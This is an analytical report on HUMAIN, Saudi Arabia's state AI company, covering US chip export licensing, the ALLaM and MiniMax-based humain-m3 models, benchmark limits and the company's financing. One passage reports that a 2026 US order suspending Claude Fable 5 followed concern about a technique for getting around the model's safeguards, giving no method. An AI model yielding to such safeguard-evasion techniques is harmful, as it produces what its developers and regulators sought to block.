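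A smaller American investment may not be enough. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The US government helped broker the deal, which was supposed to clear the way for Nvidia chips, but Kahn reported that both companies later complained about how slowly the Commerce Department approved the chip exports.

Selling a majority of HUMAIN would be a much bigger step. At the minimum valuation of $5.3 billion that Aramco's purchase implies, American investors buying new shares would have to put in more than $5.3 billion to own over half of the company. Several American technology companies could afford that. Saudi Arabia would lose control of HUMAIN, which would no longer be a state-owned company in the full sense. Listing a minority of the shares in New York would bring in American money without changing who runs the company, but nothing in the UAE rule suggests that BIS would then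 treat HUMAIN as American.

Since Soliman spoke to Hancock in September, HUMAIN has moved in the opposite direction by taking on Aramco, another Saudi state company, as a shareholder. Aramco's money helps with construction but gives the US government no new reason to trust HUMAIN with chips.

HUMAIN could also let American companies operate the chips, as Amazon will in the AI Zone. Amazon and xAI are on the UAE's list of exempt buyers. If Saudi Arabia got a similar list, the two companies might import chips without a licence while HUMAIN waited for its own licence. The kingdom would get its data centres, but HUMAIN would become more of a landlord, with less say over how its tenants use the chips.

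### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Export controls can also cut off AI models that customers use over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

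Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied, although it thought this a poor reason to withdraw the model because other public models could do what the technique had made Fable 5 do. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI.

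The order wasn't aimed at Saudi Arabia, and American customers lost access too, but it is still good evidence of how quickly the US government can act. HUMAIN waited six months for its first chip approval, whereas a Saudi company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model on the day of the order. Chips HUMAIN had installed or models it had downloaded would have kept working.

### American reactions to HUMAIN's Chinese model

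In September 2026 HUMAIN released humain-m3, an Arabic model built on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cited the Fable 5 suspension as a reason governments might prefer models they can download and run themselves, but did not report that this was HUMAIN's motive.

In November 2025 Kahn wrote that some American security experts had raised concerns about HUMAIN's links to China, because Saudi Arabia had defence technology agreements with China and Aramco had been vocal about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under President Biden, worries about G42's Chinese connections had delayed its access to chips. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) took humain-m3 as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American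 partnerships.

There is no public sign that Washington has penalised HUMAIN for the model. HUMAIN and Nvidia announced their latest expansion seven weeks after its release. The November rule restricts computing for Chinese companies, so it doesn't seem to forbid humain-m3, which HUMAIN runs for itself and its own customers. The rule could apply if MiniMax began using HUMAIN's chips to train its models or serve its customers. The unpublished conditions on HUMAIN's approval may be stricter.

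### How far Washington's veto goes

Export licences don't seem to have kept HUMAIN small so far. Ten months after the approval, its cloud was running the equivalent of about 1% of the 35,000 approved chips. Power connections and construction explain much of the gap, though talks over the security conditions may also have delayed deliveries, and HUMAIN may have had other chips elsewhere.

The veto matters more for what HUMAIN wants to build next. If Washington approved nothing further, HUMAIN could still get the 35,000 chips already approved, which would provide about 3.7% of its September target of 1.9 GW for 2030, or 2.3% of its November target of 3 GW. It could build the other data centres but would have to fill them with hardware that does not need Washington's approval.

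HUMAIN has nowhere else to get comparable chips in the same numbers, while Nvidia can sell its scarce chips to other customers. This weakens the argument that American companies need Gulf customers. Nvidia's interest in the sale does give HUMAIN an ally in Washington, though the government decides. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, mentioned HUMAIN three times when he presented the company's results in November 2025. The Commerce Department also wants Saudi Arabia to use American technology, and said when it announced the approval that it would keep supporting such exports, so refusing HUMAIN would undermine its own policy.

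HUMAIN may have lost some of that help when Huang stepped down in November 2026. Reports before his departure had described, among other things, his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had bought Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Soliman told Hancock that HUMAIN's deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments, but that losing Huang "takes something off the table". Sam Winter-Levy, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully how customers use its chips and announce fewer new deals. Meanwhile, members of Congress from both parties were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

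The other reply is that Saudi Arabia can turn to China. It already has for models, and humain-m3 shows that Washington has little power over that part of HUMAIN's business. But China is unlikely to be able to spare anything like a million chips comparable to American ones, though this could change as its industry grows. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some American chips for China itself, which would have little point if Chinese developers had all the good chips they needed at home. Even Wallstreetcn, whose commentary is enthusiastic about Chinese models, accepts that most sovereign AI projects still depend on American companies for chips, servers, cloud services or models.

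HUMAIN would concede no more to keep American chips than it would lose without them, which at present is most of its plan. Washington can probably use this dependence to demand security checks, limits on Chinese customers and perhaps a change of owners. Refusing licences outright would be harder to justify, because American companies would lose a large customer and Saudi Arabia would have a reason to buy whatever China could supply.

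## HUMAIN's models: from ALLaM to a model built on Chinese weights

HUMAIN buys its chips from American companies, but its largest known language model comes from China. On 3 September 2026 it released a preview of humain-m3, an Arabic model commissioned from MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai. Two years earlier, researchers at SDAIA had adapted a foreign model to Arabic and trained a small model from scratch. HUMAIN took over their work in 2025, so it is unclear whether it hired MiniMax because it couldn't build the model itself or because it had better uses for its staff.

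### How SDAIA made ALLaM

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, which accounts for most of the cost, developers show a model huge amounts of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Much less text is available in Arabic than in English, so developers can't make a good Arabic model just by using the same methods as for English.

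*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes how SDAIA's National Center for AI dealt with this. The team made four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained mostly on English text. The fourth, with 7 billion, was trained from scratch.

Llama 2 had few Arabic tokens in its vocabulary, so it often split Arabic words into single letters. This slows training and use, and reduces how much text the model can process at once. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, for example, fits about 1,000 Arabic words at four tokens per word and 2,000 at two. The SDAIA team compiled a vocabulary from Arabic text and added every token from it that Llama 2 lacked.

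Each new token also needed an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The team calculated these from what Llama 2 already knew. If Llama 2 would have split a new token into k old ones, with embeddings e₁ to eₖ, the new token started with their average:

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k.

Models that started from these averages learned Arabic much faster than models that started from random embeddings.

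The 7 and 13 billion versions then trained on another 1.2 trillion tokens, and the 70 billion version on 600 billion. Training on Arabic alone could have made the models lose their English, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After trying six mixtures, the team settled on 45% Arabic and 55% English. It had 270 billion tokens of original Arabic from websites, books, news and audio transcripts, and doubled that by machine-translating English text. The translations made training more stable and helped the models keep their English.

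The version trained from scratch first learned from 4 trillion English tokens and then from the same bilingual mixture. In small experiments, models that began with both languages had sometimes ended up with worse English or learned both slowly. The from-scratch version did better than the 7-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2, so SDAIA's researchers could already train a good small model without foreign weights.

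The whole project took about 5 million chip-hours on 128 to 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. With all 1,024 running, that would take about 200 days.

After pre-training, the team taught the models to follow instructions and to prefer answers that people had checked. The finished models did about twice as well as Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2 on ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions from across the Arab world:

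| Parameters | Llama 2 | ALLaM |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.8% | 68.1% |
| 70 billion | 40.8% | 75.9% |

In a comparison with other open-weight models, ALLaM 70B came first or tied for first on five of eight Arabic tests. On a translated conversation test judged by GPT-4, it scored 8.19 out of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.12. People who compared answers from several models ranked ALLaM 13B behind only GPT-4 and about level with a much larger model from the Canadian developer Cohere.

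These were good results for 2024, but Meta had already released Llama 3. Without any of SDAIA's Arabic training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tied with ALLaM 70B on Arabic high school exams and beat it on Arabic mathematics, by 59.7% to 56.8%. It scored only 36.3% on ArabicMMLU, well below the smaller version of Llama 3, probably because of a fault in the test run. SDAIA had spent months improving a base model that Meta was about to replace. Any developer that adapts someone else's model runs this risk, and has to repeat the work whenever a better base appears.

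### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN built its first consumer product, a conversational app called HUMAIN Chat, on a newer version, ALLaM 34B. The app launched in Saudi Arabia on 25 August 2025 and runs on HUMAIN's infrastructure in the kingdom. It can search the web, accept spoken Arabic in several dialects and switch between Arabic and English within a conversation.

At the launch, HUMAIN (2025) said a team of more than 120 AI specialists, 35 of them with doctorates, had built ALLaM 34B "from the ground up". That suggests they trained it from scratch, but HUMAIN also said the model built on SDAIA's earlier ones, and it didn't describe the training in nearly as much detail as the 2024 paper did. In October 2025 Arab News presented the model as a break with the practice of adapting foreign technology, but eleven months later HUMAIN was offering a Chinese company's model.

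HUMAIN's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* reports that ALLaM 34B was trained on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens, including text from over 394,000 books. Arab News called this the largest Arabic dataset anyone had used, but SDAIA had reported 540 billion Arabic tokens a year earlier, half of them machine-translated. HUMAIN's dataset was a big advance if nearly all of it was originally written in Arabic, but about the same size as SDAIA's if it included translations.

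HUMAIN also cited a check by Cohere, which found ALLaM 34B to be the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world". That wording excludes American, Chinese and European models, as well as Cohere's own. Cohere has since agreed to build Arabic models with HUMAIN, according to Middle East AI News (2026), so it is no longer an independent evaluator. Cohere had also competed for Saudi researchers. Yazeed Alnumay, a core contributor to ALLaM at SDAIA, was the first author of the paper on Cohere's Arabic model by 2025. One departure is weak evidence about a team of 120, but people who can train language models are scarce, and foreign companies want them too.

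*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) is the most detailed outside test of HUMAIN Chat. HUMAIN had released neither the model's weights nor a programming interface, so Nacar wrote 23 prompts and typed each into the app five times, which gave 115 answers. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, following instructions, safety and, where relevant, use of the right dialect.

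| Type of prompt | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Writing letters and essays | 4.92 |
| Mixing Arabic and English | 4.92 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.77 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 4.74 |
| Reasoning | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.54 |
| Dialects | 4.21 |

Modern Standard Arabic is the formal language of schools, news and official documents, but people mostly speak one of many dialects. The app had trouble with these dialects. The model usually understood them but tended to answer in formal Arabic. When Nacar asked about the weather in Riyadh in the dialect of central Arabia, the app often replied with an English weather summary. An Egyptian greeting often prompted a formal self-introduction.

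The AI judges seem to have missed some of this. They gave the Saudi and Egyptian answers perfect marks for dialect, although Nacar's own examples include replies in English and formal Arabic. The 4.21 he reports for dialects as a group also can't be an average of his overall scores for each dialect, which are about 3.8 for the two Saudi dialects and Egyptian, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine.

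Twenty-three prompts are also too few to support firm conclusions. Each category had only a handful, and asking the same question five times shows how consistent the answers are, not how the model would do on other questions. Nacar had people review some of the answers and reported that they largely agreed with the AI judges, but he gave no figures and left direct human evaluation for future work. The study is reasonable evidence that HUMAIN Chat was fluent and usable in 2025, but it can't show how ALLaM 34B ranked against its competitors because Nacar tested no other model.

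A larger test does compare models, though it used the 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri et al., 2026) uses 3,471 conversations about daily life in 13 countries, which 26 native speakers prepared in both standard Arabic and the local dialect. The model had to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options, so guessing would get 33% right. ALLaM 7B got 42% in standard Arabic and 40% in dialect. Jais-2, an Arabic model of similar size, got 74% and 71%. GPT-5 got 94% and 95%, which suggests that a large general model can know Arab customs very well without specialising in Arabic. ALLaM 34B would probably do better than the 7B version, but it would have to score more than 50 points higher to match GPT-5.

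### How humain-m3 works

The new model, humain-m3, is far larger than any model in the ALLaM family. Its base, MiniMax-M3, came out in June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. GDN Online, which carried HUMAIN's announcement, described humain-m3 as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". In the headline of its own press release, HUMAIN more bluntly called it "Developed by MiniMax" (HUMAIN, 2026).

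Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, but according to MiniMax's model card the base model uses only about 23 billion of them for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. An ordinary model puts every token through all its parameters. In a mixture of experts, many layers of the model contain a set of smaller networks (the "experts") and a router that chooses among them. When a token reaches such a layer, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the ones that scored higher:

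output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x),

where x is the token's current representation, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts and g₁ to gₖ are their weights. The next token may go to different experts. Training determines what each one does, and they rarely match neat subjects such as law or medicine.

This design lets a model store a lot without using all of it at every step. Humain-m3 uses about 5% of its parameters per token. If ALLaM 34B uses all of its parameters for every token, as earlier ALLaM versions did, humain-m3 needs about a third less computation per token despite being more than twelve times as large. But it needs much more memory, because every expert has to stay loaded in case the router chooses it next. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 428 gigabytes, compared with 34 for ALLaM 34B.

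To turn M3 into an Arabic model, MiniMax used further pre-training, the same basic method that SDAIA had applied to Llama 2:

1. Start with the finished parameters of the existing model.
2. Show it a passage of Arabic and have it predict each next token.
3. Measure the error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7.
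4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next passage.
5. Train the result to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, since further pre-training can weaken what the model had learned about both.

MiniMax's version of this used more than a trillion tokens of what HUMAIN calls "Arabic-native content", presumably text written in Arabic rather than translated into it. That is almost four times the original Arabic that SDAIA had in 2024, although the two models may count tokens differently. HUMAIN did not say who collected the text. If MiniMax did, HUMAIN mainly contributed money, but if HUMAIN did, it supplied the scarcest ingredient and the model is more of a joint product than the headline suggests.

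### What a score of 89.37% measures

Humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks, as Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) reported. HUMAIN published these scores for comparison:

| Model | Average on seven Arabic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3, the base model | About 80.3% |

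The Arabic training removed almost half of the base model's errors. MiniMax-M3, the base model, got 19.7% of the answers wrong, and humain-m3 got 10.6% wrong. This gain is more impressive than humain-m3's lead over Claude Opus 5, which was about 16% fewer errors.

Tests like these consist mostly of exam questions. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) describes a Stanford leaderboard that also averages seven public Arabic benchmarks. Three draw on school exams or on an Arabic translation of MMLU, an American test of general knowledge. The other four cover grammar, safety, a mixture of language tasks, and answering questions from a passage. All except the passage benchmark are multiple-choice. A model could do well on all seven and still write a poor letter, misunderstand a Moroccan caller or fail to fix a ministry's software.

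Test conditions also affect the scores. Mai and colleagues switched off "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning many models do before answering, and excluded models that don't allow this. They found a bug that had removed the background passages from some questions, and corrected it in June 2026. HUMAIN's comparison with Claude and GPT depends on similar choices, and a gap of two percentage points is small enough for those choices to matter.

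A more serious concern is that the questions may have been in the model's training data. The benchmarks are public, and a trillion tokens of Arabic is such a large share of what exists that it could easily include past school exams and their answers. Bari and colleagues recognized this problem in 2024 and gave more weight to Saudi exam questions that the people training ALLaM had never had access to. A similar private test would be better evidence of humain-m3's abilities than another public one.

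Researchers have started to write tests that are closer to real work. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise*, released in May 2026 before humain-m3 existed, includes legal questions that a model has to answer first with the relevant statute provided and then without it. Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, which describes a rival model family from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, also says that the usual evaluations miss part of what makes a model useful in conversation. The developers worked on keeping the models faithful to what a user had said earlier and on organising long answers, which multiple-choice questions can't test.

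The models that humain-m3 beat are no longer the best ones. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models for general ability and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. All three came out after humain-m3. They may well have passed it in Arabic too, since general models have tended to improve in Arabic as they improve overall. HUMAIN's announcement gave no scores for coding or English, so it is unclear how much of the base model's other ability humain-m3 retained after the Arabic training.

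### The weights and the licence

HUMAIN first made humain-m3 available only through HUMAIN Node, its platform for using AI models over the internet. It planned to release the weights in October 2026, once safety training was complete. LLM Reference's *HUMAIN M3* listed them as "Not released" a few days after the launch, and HUMAIN does not appear to have released them by early December. Two-month delays are common in AI, and more safety training would be a good reason for one. But until HUMAIN releases the weights, outsiders can't examine them, run the model on their own machines or repeat HUMAIN's tests directly on the weights.

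HUMAIN intends to use the MiniMax Community License for the release, which MiniMax (2026) wrote for the base model. The license allows non-commercial use. A company that makes money from the model must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3", and one with more than $20 million in annual revenue must get written permission first. If the same terms apply to humain-m3, a large Saudi bank that downloads the model would need permission from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, to use it commercially. HUMAIN may have negotiated wider rights for itself and its cloud customers, but its contract with MiniMax isn't public.

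If HUMAIN breached the licence, MiniMax could sue but couldn't switch off a copy already running in Riyadh. HUMAIN depends on MiniMax more for the next base model than for the current one. If MiniMax didn't release the next model's weights, HUMAIN would have to keep using M3, buy access or find another developer.

### Mistral and the plans for December

HUMAIN already has other developers to turn to. On 24 August 2026, ten days before the launch of humain-m3, Mistral (2026) announced that it would work with HUMAIN on cybersecurity and voice models, and that the two planned to develop frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic. Mistral, which also publishes open-weight models, valued the collaboration at "hundreds of millions of Euros" but did not say who would pay whom or over how many years.

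Most of the other terms were tentative. Mistral will "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres, the companies "plan" to sell jointly to regulated industries such as finance, and both mentioned later commercial agreements. The deal could still be more valuable to HUMAIN than the one with MiniMax, because joint development could give its researchers experience of making a large model, depending on who does the training. If Mistral's engineers train the model in Paris and send over the result, HUMAIN will have bought a second model much as it bought the first, without its researchers gaining that experience.

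HUMAIN Node is meant to make the choice of model developer less important. Middle East AI News describes it as a marketplace where customers can change models while keeping the same computing, data and security arrangements. This makes HUMAIN somewhat less dependent on any one supplier and means it can earn money from other companies' models without making its own. At the end of August 2026, Amin still listed ALLaM and a product called Humain Voice among the things the company had built, alongside its "model library", according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026).

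In November, Amin presented HUMAIN's next products in Riyadh. Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reported that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, the largest in the world, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. HUMAIN+, a learning platform for everyone from students to executives, would follow in 2027. Alhamawi also reported that HUMAIN would own its entire stack, "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom".

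"Available in Saudi Arabia" could mean only that HUMAIN will host the model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as large models often are, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight of the Blackwell chips in HUMAIN's cloud has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so HUMAIN could run someone else's model of this size on a small part of the equipment it had in September. Training one would take thousands of chips for months, and nothing HUMAIN has announced suggests that it had done so. The promise of a fully Saudi stack is also hard to reconcile with American chips, and with a Chinese model if humain-m3 is still part of it.

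### Could HUMAIN have trained it?

The simplest explanation for humain-m3 is that HUMAIN can't yet train a model of that quality. Its own largest known model has 34 billion parameters, and it went to an outside company even for the Arabic training, which SDAIA's researchers had done themselves in 2024. Starting from a foreign base model was not new, but having a foreign company adapt it as well was a step backwards in independence.

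Computing power was probably not the obstacle. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For 23 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens, that is

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

SDAIA's A100 chips each ran at about 150 trillion operations a second in practice. At that speed, the Arabic training would have taken around 256,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the chip-hours SDAIA used for the whole ALLaM project. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $500,000. The true cost may have been several times higher, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently and the final run is only part of the work. Even so, it would have been tiny for a company that received $2.6 billion from Aramco two months later.

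HUMAIN could also have afforded to train the base model from scratch. If MiniMax used 20 trillion tokens, typical for a model of this kind, the same calculation gives about 5 million A100 chip-hours (roughly the ALLaM total), or $10 million. But developers usually run many failed experiments first, and they also need good data, people who can tell why a run is failing, and a lot of further training afterwards. MiniMax had been building up experience with all this since 2022, while HUMAIN's team of about 120 has much less experience at this scale. The estimate also doesn't apply to the strongest American models, whose developers spend far more on computing than MiniMax does.

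So HUMAIN seems to have lacked experience more than money or chips. This is partly a guess, because HUMAIN has never said it tried to train such a model and failed. It may have judged that MiniMax, which knew its own model and had the training software ready, could do the Arabic work faster. Humain-m3 came out only about three months after its base model.

This speed is a large part of the argument for adapting open-weight models. Leading models go out of date within months, so a company that spent a year training its own might end up with a worse model than it could download for free. SDAIA's researchers similarly argued in 2024 that adapting a strong open model would avoid much of the cost and energy of training one from scratch. The Stanford leaderboard gives some support to the case for adapting. In December 2025, four of its top ten models were general open-weight ones, three of them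 Chinese, and all four scored higher than the open Arabic-specialised models. Mai and colleagues thought the specialised models' age might explain their low scores, since the newest dated from October 2024. But that is also a reason to adapt, because a company with a small team can't easily keep its own models up to date.

HUMAIN's customers may not need a better model than OpenAI's. A ministry that wants its records to stay in Saudi Arabia has to choose among models that run there, so the relevant comparison is with the base model, which anyone can download. Humain-m3 scored nine points higher. By this standard the money was probably well spent, unless HUMAIN paid MiniMax far more than the work cost.

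Adapting a foreign model is therefore a sensible policy for a company in HUMAIN's position, but paying the foreign developer to do the adapting is harder to defend in the long term. The experience stays in Shanghai, and PIF said it founded HUMAIN to build that skill in Saudi Arabia. SDAIA's method for Llama 2 is public and the computing is cheap, so HUMAIN could have its own researchers do the Arabic training on the next base model that comes out, from MiniMax or anyone else.

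## Where HUMAIN's money comes from and where it goes

HUMAIN doesn't appear to have published its revenue, profit or total debt. Martin (2026) asked Tareq Amin how much outside money the company had raised in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, an interview for the news site Semafor. Amin answered with a goal of 30% from shareholders and 70% from third parties, and said he was getting close to it. HUMAIN's announced deals show where some of its money came from, but not whether the business earns any.

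### What the data centres would cost

Amin told Martin that the industry spends an average of $11–12 million per megawatt on building data centres. For 3 GW, which he was already giving as HUMAIN's goal in September 2026, that is

3,000 × $11–12 million = $33–36 billion.

HUMAIN's first plans imply almost the same price. PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund* reported in 2025 that the company wanted to spend $77 billion on 6.6 GW, or $11.7 million per megawatt.

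Neither figure seems to include the chips, which would at least double the bill. In November 2026 HUMAIN arranged a loan of up to $293 million to buy chips for about 25 MW of capacity. That is another $11.7 million per megawatt, and loans rarely cover the full price. But Amin said that when HUMAIN builds a data centre for one of the biggest cloud companies, the customer buys the chips.

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the whole Saudi AI and cloud expansion will cost up to $42 billion by 2030. If HUMAIN reached its 3 GW target, its buildings alone would use about four-fifths of that, before counting chips or other companies' projects. The two figures are consistent only if HUMAIN falls well short of its target, and Alvarez & Marsal does assume that developers will deliver only about half of what they have announced. Buildings for half of HUMAIN's target capacity would cost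 about $17 billion, which leaves room in the estimate for its competitors.

### The money coming in

| Source | Amount | Whose money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | Not published | State | Paying since 2025 |
| Aramco | $2.6 billion | Almost all state | Cash due during 2026 |
| Infra, loans | Up to $667 million | State | Signed in November 2026 |
| Infra, rest of its January framework | About $533 million | State | Non-binding terms |
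| Blackstone and AirTrunk | About $3 billion | Private investors and a Canadian pension fund | Partnership from October 2025 |
| Package with Goldman Sachs as adviser | At least $5.3 billion | Not known | In preparation in May 2026 |
| Data centre fund | $2.5 billion | Outside investors | Plan from September 2026 |
| Share listing | Not set | Public investors | Planned by 2029 |

The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) is a state lender chaired by the economy minister. In January 2026, Infra and HUMAIN agreed non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW of data centres, according to Zawya. The loans they signed on 8 November made just over half of that amount binding. Arab News reported that these were the first loans under Infra's programme for AI data centres.

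Less than half of the $667 million is for chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the other loan, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The article describes this as a bet that power connections will soon be scarcer than chips, which is reasonable given how long transformers take to arrive. A state lender can make this bet, but a bank would probably refuse to pay for a 1 GW connection when the borrower has money for 25 MW of chips. Infra will have solved the problem of each party waiting for the others to act if customers come, but the state will own very large, idle substations if they don't.

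The clearest case of private money is HUMAIN's partnership with Blackstone and AirTrunk, a company Blackstone owns with the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. Bloomberg described "an initial investment of about $3 billion" but didn't say how the partners would split it. Amin told Martin that Blackstone had committed the whole amount.

The other private funding is still only planned. HUMAIN chose Goldman Sachs to advise on a package of at least $5.3 billion for 2 GW of data centres and chips, according to two people who spoke to Maccioni for Reuters. At Amin's price, the buildings alone would cost $22–24 billion, so either the package will grow a lot or most of the money will have to come from elsewhere. The $2.5 billion fund is closer in size to the project it would help pay for, since 250 MW at $10 million per megawatt would cost $2.5 billion. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Plans $2.5B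 Saudi Data Centre Fund* reported that BSF Capital, an investment bank in Riyadh, would manage the fund and approach investors once the securities regulator approved it. The fund could use both debt and equity.

HUMAIN also borrows against its customers' contracts. A technology company signs an offtake agreement, committing to pay for computing capacity over multiple years, and a lender accepts those future payments as security. The lender's main concern is then whether the customer can pay. Amin said in Martin (2026), *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, that such contracts had helped HUMAIN raise debt faster because they were all "bankable", but he didn't name the lenders or the amounts. He also said that he could build faster but was waiting for customers, because lenders first ask who will buy the capacity.

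If that account is accurate, lenders are already imposing some of the discipline Kornai thought state companies lacked. A company that has to find a customer before it can borrow does not have a fully soft budget constraint. But Amin's goal of 70% from third parties is a poor measure of that discipline. Infra is not a shareholder, so its loans presumably count towards the 70%, and HUMAIN could reach the goal without borrowing from anyone who would let it fail.

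### Why PIF wants to pay less

*HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reported that PIF was pressing the companies it had created to rely less on state money, because the fund was short of cash and its returns were falling. The pressure started before the war with Iran. In August 2025 PIF disclosed that it had written down its largest construction projects by $8 billion, according to *Saudi's Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* (Hancock, 2026). Annahar's *Public Investment Fund 2026–2030 strategy* found signs of strain in the fund's 2024 accounts, including higher funding costs and more borrowing. The law firm Steptoe quotes al-Rumayyan as saying that PIF would concentrate on "must-haves" and delay "good-to-haves".

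Under its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Public Investment Fund (PIF) judges investments partly by whether they can attract outside investors, and moves its own money elsewhere when they can't. It expects its companies to grow using PIF's capital, their own profits and private investment. HUMAIN has published no profits, so for now it depends on PIF's capital and private investment.

The war then made the state's finances worse. The government had planned a deficit of 165 billion riyals ($44 billion) for 2026, Zawya reported. By late November, the government expected a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), almost 50% more, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Oil activity shrank by 14.6% in the year to the third quarter, according to 刘's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the budget.

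The cabinet cut total spending for 2027 by about 3%, to 1.39 trillion riyals, although military spending will rise. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reported that cuts to utility subsidies would offset a 31% increase in the government's financing costs. Those cuts could affect HUMAIN, which advertises cheap and predictable electricity to customers.

The state could still afford HUMAIN. Amin wants shareholders to pay 30% of the $33–36 billion, which would be $10–11 billion over about four years. That is roughly $2.6 billion a year, or 0.3% of PIF's assets. The government can also still borrow. It expects its debt to be about 36% of GDP at the end of 2027, which is low by international standards, and when it sold $3.25 billion of Islamic bonds abroad in September, investors ordered five times as much. But PIF has more than 220 companies, and many of them also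 want to be treated as exceptions.

HUMAIN has so far been treated better than most PIF companies. The crown prince chairs it, and it has kept its building plans while other Saudi projects shrank. It also gets help that doesn't appear in any budget, such as the energy ministry's commitment of 16 GW of power, more than five times what HUMAIN wants to build by 2030. In November 2026, after PIF had spent months telling its companies to rely less on the state, HUMAIN raised new money from Aramco and Infra. PIF may be paying less than it would have, but the Saudi state is still funding HUMAIN.

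### The stakes in xAI and other companies

HUMAIN's largest known investment is the $3 billion it put into xAI, which it announced on 18 February 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares, according to Arab News. SpaceX has since listed on the stock market. Amin called the investment "a home run", but HUMAIN hasn't said what its shares are worth. PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, but it is unclear whether that includes HUMAIN's shares.

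At Amin's prices, the $3 billion HUMAIN spent on shares would pay for at least 250 MW of data centres. HUMAIN now wants $2.5 billion from outside investors for 250 MW. The $3 billion probably came from PIF, which was still HUMAIN's only shareholder in February. If the shares have risen as much as Amin suggests, buying them first may have been the better use of the money, and HUMAIN could sell some to pay for construction.

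The investment also makes the price of Aramco's stake look odd. If Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash bought 49% of HUMAIN, the 51% that PIF kept was worth

2.6 × 51 / 49 = $2.7 billion.

PIF's share would then be worth less than HUMAIN had paid for its xAI stake alone, even though HUMAIN also has a cloud business, models and staff. Aramco also contributed computing assets, which would raise the figure, and HUMAIN may have had debts that lowered it. Or Aramco and PIF may have settled the terms before February and not changed them. In any case, $5.3 billion looks even more like a minimum value for the whole of HUMAIN.

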